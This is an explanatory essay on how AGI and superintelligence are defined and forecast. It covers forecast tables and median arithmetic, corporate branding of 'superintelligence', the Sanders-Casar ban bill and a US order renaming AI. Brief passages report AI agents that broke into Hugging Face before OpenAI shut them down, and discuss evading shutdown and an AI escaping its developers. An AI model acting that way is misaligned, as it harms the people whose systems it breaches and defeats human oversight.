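The project defines AGI as top-expert-dominating AI, a much higher bar than either of Metaculus' versions. Others use "superintelligence" for milestones below the project's ASI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, but he applies the word to systems that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks. A reader who knew only the project's definitions would think he was predicting something much more powerful.

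### Verdicts by vote, and by cost

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute required AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It counts AGI as having arrived when most experts on a panel agree that it exists. Using a panel rather than a fixed test lets experts notice when a system passes by a trick, but their standards may drift before they vote.

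AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. A robot surgeon that outperformed every human surgeon but cost ten times as much would not meet this standard.

Small changes in wording can shift the answers by decades. In the group's survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines able to do every *task* and 2116 for machines able to do every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second event cannot come after the first, yet its median date was 69 years later. At least one of the medians must reflect how people responded to the question more than what they believed about AI.

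### The dates

Every forecast in the table is older than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Event | Forecasters | Made | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Superintelligent AI | 332 Metaculus users | October 2025 | 33 months after weakly general AI | Weakly general AI exists |
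| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Unclear |
| Automated coder | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Unclear |
| ASI | AI Futures Project | About January 2026 | 2034 | Unclear |
| AGI, by a panel's verdict | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| AGI, by a panel's verdict | The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
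| High-level machine intelligence | 2,778 AI researchers | Late 2023 | 2047 | No major disruption to science |

Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved it earlier from late 2029. Lifland's previous date was early 2032, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The project's 2034 date for superintelligence appears in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian. That date is probably outdated, since the project has since shortened its other timelines.

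None of these groups seems to have published a new median since the proof. The latest revisions came just before it, in response to a METR investigation at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate draws partly on unreleased models, which Epoch's public index leaves out. The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines again. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, and wrote that if nobody slowed development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

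After the proof, Wang argued that AI research is intellectually easier than the Riemann hypothesis. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports his conclusion that models can therefore automate AI research. He gave no date, so the table cannot include his argument.

### Forecasts that people can look back on

The target dates of some well-known predictions will soon pass, and one already has. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. He was wrong by his own account, since a few weeks after that date he was still predicting such AI for the future.

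Amodei's forecast has the next deadline, the end of 2027. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who has collected executives' forecasts, quotes him as saying in January 2025 that he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. The double "almost" makes this easier to satisfy than most definitions of ASI, but the failures at judgement and long-term learning described earlier suggest that no system had met it by December 2026.

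Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 has an unusually clear test. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by then, under detailed written rules. A win would show that a machine can pass for human in conversation, which is less than Kurzweil means by human-level AI. The only threshold for his 2045 singularity is a billionfold increase in intelligence, which has no agreed measure.

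Altman wrote in a September 2024 essay that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days after the essay is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and five thousand is June 2038. About 800 days had passed by the beginning of December 2026. Even in 2038 it would be difficult to call him wrong, because he wrote only that superintelligence was possible in that time and that it might take longer.

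### Three reasons for different dates

People who give different dates may be using different definitions, expecting different rates of progress, or allowing different amounts of time between AGI and ASI. Matuschak and the Manifold traders differ only in their definitions, so they could agree on the day a system will build the model Ferrari and still disagree about what to call it.

The effect of the expected rate is easiest to see in a simple model from the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It uses *coding uplift*, the factor u by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A factor of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that u − 1 doubles every D months until u reaches U, the uplift at which a company could do without human coders. The wait is:

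$$\text{months}=D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2 (u), a doubling time of 5 months (D) and a required uplift of 20 (U). The uplift above 1 has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 would delay it by less than four months. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring it forward by more than six months. Shortening the doubling time by 30% therefore moves this milestone more than raising the required uplift by 60%.

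The project likes this method partly because its threshold is less uncertain than the one in its older method, which extrapolated METR's time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. The project also uses a third method, based on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. Their agreement is some reassurance, but he chose the inputs to all of them, and the project acknowledges that he and his colleagues may have chosen numbers that fitted their existing views.

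To illustrate the third cause, suppose that Ana and Ben define AGI in the same way and both expect it in 2032. Ana thinks AGI will quickly improve itself, so she expects ASI one year later, in 2033. Ben thinks experiments, chips and factories will slow it down, so he expects ASI ten years later, in 2042. If a newspaper prints only their ASI dates, Ana appears more optimistic about current AI, even though she and Ben agree about everything that will happen before 2032. Evidence about returns to AI research could change their minds about the gap between AGI and ASI, but a benchmark result in 2027 need not.

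In the same example, Carla expects AGI in 2040 and ASI two years later. She and Ben expect ASI in the same year, but they disagree about when AGI will arrive and how long ASI will take after that. Two forecasters who agree on the year of ASI may therefore expect quite different worlds before then.

Real forecasters also differ in this way. In the LessWrong discussion of the April update, one commenter said their views were close to Lifland's, but with an earlier date for the automated coder and a later one for top-expert-dominating AI. Averaging the two dates would hide that difference.

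### Why two medians do not add up

Adding the median gap between AGI and ASI to the median date for AGI can give a date for ASI that conflicts with other forecasts. On 30 October 2025, the page for Metaculus' easier AGI question showed a median date of October 2027 and a median gap of 32.8 months, which together put superintelligence in July 2030. But the same page listed June 2033 for the first general AI system, which must be able to assemble a model car and pass some exams, so the sum puts superintelligence almost three years before that system.

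One problem is that different people answered the three questions. The arithmetic would be wrong even if one person had answered all three, because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates. In July 2025 the median gap was 29.9 months, but forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would exceed ten years and a 12.1% chance that it would exceed fifty, according to Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021).

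A small invented example shows what such tails do. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 15 years, and the gap to ASI is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 20 years. The medians are 4 and 3, which add up to 7. If the two waits are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

| | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 3 years | Gap of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI in 2 years** | 3 | 5 | 22 |
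| **AGI in 4 years** | 5 | 7 | 24 |
| **AGI in 15 years** | 16 | 18 | 35 |

The median total is 16 years, more than twice the sum of the two medians, because five of the nine combinations include a long delay. The result also depends on whether the two waits are correlated. If a quick AGI always brought a short gap and a slow AGI a long one, only the totals 3, 7 and 35 would remain, and the median would be 7. A forecaster who wants a median for ASI therefore has to combine the whole distributions and say how the two steps are related.

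Long tails also make the median year later than the most likely year. A year can be more likely than any other even if the event has less than a 50% chance of happening by then. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI coding autonomously by 2027, which the group described at the time as the most likely date. Many readers took the scenario as a prediction that everything in it would happen on schedule. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had asked whether the scenario's writers really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no". In August 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

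### If nothing slows it down

"Unclear" in the table refers to an ambiguity that the AI Futures Project found in its own work. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns caused by governments and other non-technical factors, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Since August, the project has assumed in all its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

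A forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI development can give a much earlier date than an unconditional one. Suppose ASI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening. The unconditional chance of ASI by 2032 is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%, so the unconditional median falls after 2032. After the pauses of 2026, it would be odd to give a slowdown no chance. Anyone who quotes the project's date as an unconditional prediction leaves out the assumption that nobody slows development.

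The Forecasting Research Institute's condition also makes the median year earlier. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. For someone who holds both views, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median is later than 2050. News reports will usually give 2050 as the answer.

"If nobody slows AI" can also refer either to the futures in which nobody happens to intervene or to all futures, with any interventions prevented. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that conditional forecasts often fail to answer the causal question people care about. Suppose AI will be either fast, with ASI in 2030, or slow, with ASI in 2045, and each has a 50% chance. People would probably intervene more often in the fast case, say 80% of the time, compared with 20% in the slow case. Four-fifths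 of the futures without an intervention would then be slow. A forecaster who looks only at those futures will therefore give 2045 an 80% chance, while one who imagines preventing interventions in every future will give 2030 and 2045 equal chances. The AI Futures Project's wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", fits the second reading better.

### Who moved the bar?

Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of making the standard stricter whenever a machine comes close to meeting it, and sceptics accuse enthusiasts of making it looser until the latest product qualifies. Some of these changes have an innocent explanation. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, said that the term AGI made sense when AGI was a distant prospect and AI systems could only do narrow things such as play chess or Go, but that it is less informative now that systems are fairly general.

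A revised definition is usually a correction rather than a change if its author can show how a system could pass the old test without having the ability it was meant to detect, or fail it despite having the ability, and if the author states the new test before knowing which systems will pass. By this rule, Metaculus could replace the Loebner format without changing its standard, because the Loebner contest no longer exists and can't be used to test a system. A critic who adds a requirement the day after a machine meets the old one has changed the definition, even if the new requirement sounds sensible.

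ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is the most obvious example for anyone who accuses sceptics of raising the bar for AGI. In spring 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the claim in its headline to the ARC Prize Foundation. After GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, the foundation denied that such a score proves AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation said it had made this clear at the launch. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, had also claimed only that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The distinction between progress and proof is sound, because a system could master closed puzzles with fixed rules and still fail in an open-ended world.

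This evidence suggests that the foundation kept its definition and that the headline was exaggerated, perhaps with the foundation's encouragement. Chollet has long held that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. That definition stays the same when the tests change. Its weakness is that no test score can satisfy it, because someone may later devise another such task.

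OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that needs little supervision and outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". At Astra's launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left them to decide whether Astra qualified, but said he personally thought it did (Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*).

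Brockman named no fault in the charter's definition and proposed no test to replace it, so by the same rule he changed the standard. The charter's definition was still usable. Goldstuck cites scores of 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one of office automation, which are hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most paid work, though neither comes with a human score for comparison. OpenAI has not changed its written definition, and its launch page did not call Astra an AGI. Brockman also framed his claim as a guess about how people will look back on the model in a few years.

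### Forecasts without the word "superintelligence"

Altman said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super-useful term", and the case for dropping "ASI" is stronger. *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* (Donovan, 2025) compares superintelligence with nuclear fusion and with quantum computers able to break codes. Donovan argues that engineers in those fields know what they are aiming at, whereas nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence. Governments and investors may therefore redirect money towards it for years without anyone having to admit failure.

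Narrower milestones are more useful for planning than a single date for artificial superintelligence (ASI). In a late 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described rapid progress through feats that AI executives often promise, such as a novel that wins a Pulitzer Prize, years of research done in days or weeks, and a cure for cancer. Experts gave such a scenario a 23% chance of happening by 2030. Different feats matter to different groups. A software company should care about when AI can automate coding, and a drug regulator about when it can compress years of medical research into days or weeks.

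Narrow criteria can be hard to apply, even for the forecaster who wrote them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After the summer's wave of theorems she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it for *Hurtling through 2026*, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Replacing the word "superintelligence" with a list of abilities would also have drawbacks. A list can contain only the abilities people thought to include, and a system far beyond human intelligence would matter largely because of abilities nobody had listed. Companies can also train an AI to pass the listed milestones without making it more capable elsewhere. And some decisions depend on whether one system has several abilities at once. An AI that can write software, persuade strangers and run a laboratory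 poses a different control problem from three systems that each do one of these things. A government that tracked only separate milestones could see all of them passed without checking whether a single machine could now do everything on the list better than the people in charge of it.

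## How companies, campaigners and governments use the word

Forecasters can make a question clearer by replacing "superintelligence" with a list of abilities, but companies and governments have mostly kept the word and changed what it covers. By the end of 2026, Meta was using it for a planned product, two American lawmakers for a machine they wanted to outlaw, and the White House for all existing AI systems.

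### Personal and humanist superintelligence

In a July 2025 essay, Zuckerberg described Meta's "personal superintelligence" as an assistant that knows its users well and helps them reach their own goals, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what they do. He said that rivals instead want superintelligence to automate all valuable work. "Personal" refers to whom the AI will serve, and the essay doesn't specify how capable it must be. On the same day, however, Zuckerberg gave investors his strict definition of superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

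The investors' version is easy to test, because a single task that people do better would show that Meta had not built it. The essay's version is much harder to disprove. A user can judge whether an assistant helped her reach a goal, but a good calendar can also help with that, so nobody could show that Meta was wrong to launch an assistant under this name.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits, and tends to specialise in particular problems. One of his examples is a medical superintelligence that diagnoses illness at expert level.

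That example can be tested. Earlier in 2025, Microsoft had tried its diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it got about 85% right, while 21 doctors averaged about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital. But even a perfect score would show only that the system is superhuman at diagnosis. In the framework of Morris and colleagues, it would be a narrow system, like AlphaFold.

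The other half of Suleyman's definition is that the AI always serves people, which one harmful act would disprove but no number of harmless ones could prove. This requirement also excludes the machine that most of the older literature is about. If a system far more intelligent than any person escaped its developers, it would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not a humanist one by Microsoft's. A specialised diagnostic tool could meet Microsoft's definition but not Bostrom's.

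Both companies have therefore made it possible for superintelligence to arrive at a product launch, on a date that the seller chooses.

### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, along with people from outside the field such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

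The statement's introduction defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, which also allows a few exceptions and doesn't specify by how much AI must outperform people. "All humans" most naturally means each individual, though it could also mean everyone working together. No frontier model meets the definition even on the easier, individual reading, because people are still better at judging research and at learning a job over several months.

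For the signatories, the arrival of superintelligence would mean that the prohibition had failed. By the time anyone could confirm that a machine outperformed everyone at essentially everything, it would be too late to prevent superintelligence. A law based on this definition would therefore need an earlier trigger.

### The bill to ban it

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Each went to a committee, and neither has become law. The bill is unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before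 this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either surpasses people's cognitive performance and abilities "across most domains" or is capable enough to "destroy or disempower humanity", which includes overthrowing the federal government.

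*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

| Wording | What the system must do | Does a frontier model of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
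| Sanders and Casar, earlier summary | Match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Almost certainly |
| Sanders and Casar, on introduction | Exceed human performance across most domains | Yes if "human" means an average adult, probably not if it means an expert |

The last answer depends on whom the model is compared with, which the announcement does not specify. A frontier model can write a working program, draft a contract and translate Korean into Finnish, while an average adult cannot do any of the three. AI's failures on freelance projects do not change this comparison much, because an average adult given a random selection of animation, architecture and audio projects would probably fail at nearly all of them too. Compared with professionals in each field, however, the model falls short because of those failures.

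The meaning of "most domains" also depends on who draws up the list. Suppose officials list 20 domains and a model outperforms people in 11 of them, including physics, chemistry and biology. That is a majority, so the model is illegal. If the officials count the three sciences as one domain, the same model outperforms people in 9 of 18 domains, which is exactly half, so it is legal.

A court would apply the statute, not the announcement. American courts usually read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and this bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also describe superintelligence as something still to be prevented. A judge would therefore probably choose the comparison with experts, under which current models are legal, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of that.

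Under the second part of the definition, an AI could qualify even if it were mediocre at everything except designing and releasing a deadly virus. No public evidence shows that a current model could disempower humanity, and OpenAI shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. But nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from partial skills such as evading shutdown.

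The sponsors also describe their target as AI that people cannot control. A statement of 3 September from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders refers to systems that humanity "cannot fully control". On 30 November, Casar again called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", in a post quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These descriptions concern control rather than intelligence. If Microsoft built a general system that outperformed people in most domains and always obeyed them, the definition would prohibit it even though these descriptions would not cover it.

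The House bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would instead depend on a computing threshold. The Standard reports that the pause would generally apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice that many operations. The pause would therefore cover today's frontier models whether or not anyone considers them superintelligent.

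The label would still matter for models already on sale. During the pause, a company could not train or fine-tune a covered model, but it could apparently keep offering one it had already released. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the ban would also prohibit people from acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, and the sponsors want the new department to supervise its destruction. If an executive claimed that his company's model was a superintelligence, prosecutors could use the claim as evidence.

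An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, defines artificial superintelligence more strictly. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* paraphrases the definition as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. A system would need all three properties, so a highly capable model that could not modify itself would not qualify. The bill would have the government evaluate such projects instead of banning them.

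Amodei's proposal for legislation, published on 30 November, shows that lawmakers could slow AI development without defining superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, it includes safety tests that a model must pass and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A regulator could enforce the wait by counting days. Casar objects that slowing development is not enough. This disagreement is about policy and would remain even if everyone used the same definitions.

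### The order that renamed AI

On 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar answered that AI superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. But the two men meant different things by the word. Trump had just announced that his government would replace the word "artificial", which he said makes intelligence "sound fake", with "super". In *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Common Dreams inferred from his remarks that he did not know the word already had a specific meaning in AI.

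Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), a week later, on 29 September. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he had already renamed a gulf and a lake. *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (Hindustan Times) prints the full text. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents, as far as the law permits, and "will not acknowledge" the old terms. They do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, and the order does not change any statute.

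The order's first section praises "today's frontier systems" and claims that their abilities amount to a new era. Its third section defines Super Intelligence far more broadly, as anything that meets the definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Congress wrote that definition for a law that coordinates AI research, where its breadth did little harm.

The definition, reproduced in part in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, is broad enough to include an ordinary spam filter that learns from examples.

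| What the statute requires | What the spam filter does |
|---|---|
| A machine-based system with objectives that people have defined | Runs on a mail server to keep junk out of the inbox |
| Predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment | Predicts which messages are junk and moves them to another folder |
| Inputs from machines and people, used to perceive an environment | Reads incoming mail and users' reports of spam |
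| Automated analysis that turns those perceptions into a model | Learns how often each word appears in spam and in other mail |
| Use of the model to produce options for information or action | Labels each message and decides where to put it |

The model can be simple. Suppose half of all incoming messages are spam, and the word "lottery" appears in 10% of the spam and 0.1% of the rest. A message containing the word is then a hundred times as likely to be spam as not, so the filter rates it 99% likely to be spam. Programmers were building filters like this in 2002. A filter that only blocks a fixed list of addresses probably would not qualify, because it learns no model. One could also dispute whether software that reads email "perceives" anything, but the same doubt would apply to a chatbot.

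In the US government's sense, Super Intelligence arrived decades ago. A federal report that an agency uses 14 super intelligence systems means only that it uses 14 AI systems. It is not evidence that the government believes machines have surpassed people. The order also makes warnings harder to phrase, because an official who wants to discuss superintelligence in Bostrom's sense must now distinguish it from ordinary AI, such as the systems that sort mail.

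### A better definition, if there is one

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities praised in the order's first section. There seems to be no public report that he delivered one, but he may still have met the deadline. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not say whether the proposal will be made public.

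A definition based on the first section would not necessarily set a clear threshold. That section describes frontier systems as amplifying human ingenuity and letting people achieve what was previously impossible, a description that also fits older tools such as the telescope. It does not require a machine to outperform anyone. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, adds that only Congress can change the statutory definition. If Congress narrowed it, some technologies could drop out of laws that rely on the current wording. A spam filter, for example, might lose both its legal status as AI and its new name.

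Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that federal language may drift from international standards and state laws, which still refer to AI. Diplomatic language has already diverged. In late September Axios reported that the US and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. In official American usage the two names mean the same thing, but a reader who knows only the older meaning of "superintelligence" could think the governments had agreed to discuss a machine that does not yet exist.

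The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on the same day as the order, also has a title that doesn't match its contents. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the passages quoted by Arnold & Porter apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". The developer of a spam filter has no duties under the accord, although spam filters count as super intelligence under the order.

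Trump has tried to spread the term beyond the government. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) says that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. If such a rule took effect, investors could no longer tell from the term alone whether a company had made a major advance or bought ordinary AI software.

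According to the same article, Musk corrected himself at a White House event to say "SI" instead of "AI". His post of 22 November also spells the term as two words, as the order does. He can hardly have meant it in the official sense, because he would have had no reason to announce that AI in general had arrived. But as more people adopt the official term, readers will have to work out each time which meaning a speaker intends.

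### Is it mainly marketing?

The renaming was openly a branding exercise. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter limits on the technology and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes Trump comparing the word "artificial" with "fake news". The order also gives as a reason that the old term no longer reflects what frontier systems can do, but it applies the new term to every other AI system as well.

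Companies can also use the word to promise an enormous market and attract researchers, and they commit to nothing if nobody defines it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his next company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By the following spring, investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call even the older term "artificial intelligence" a marketing label.

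People who want development stopped also use the word, which suggests that it is more than a sales term. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, which would outlaw their employers' main project. Scholz, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

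Bender and Hanna argue that AI enthusiasts and people who predict doom both believe the technology is immensely powerful, so a frightening warning can advertise a product as well as praise does. They are right about the effect, as Wang's post in November showed. But someone's motive for giving a warning can't be inferred from its effect on sales. What the speaker gives up is a better guide. Someone who endorses a bill with little chance of passing gives up little, though it may annoy their employer. Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September to warn that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks is harder to interpret, because the delay was expensive but a reputation for caution also helps to sell Claude.

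The word also predates the AI business. Good described his ultraintelligent machine in 1965 and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, and neither had a model to sell. Marketing therefore explains much of how Meta and the White House use the term, but not where the idea came from or why some of the industry's own employees fear it.

Knowing why people talk about a machine doesn't settle what it can do. In the 1920s, American companies sold radium water as a tonic, and doctors warned that it was dangerous. "Radium" was both a marketing term and the name of a real poison. Some bottles contained enough to kill the customer, while others contained almost none. People could tell them apart with an instrument, whatever was printed on the label.
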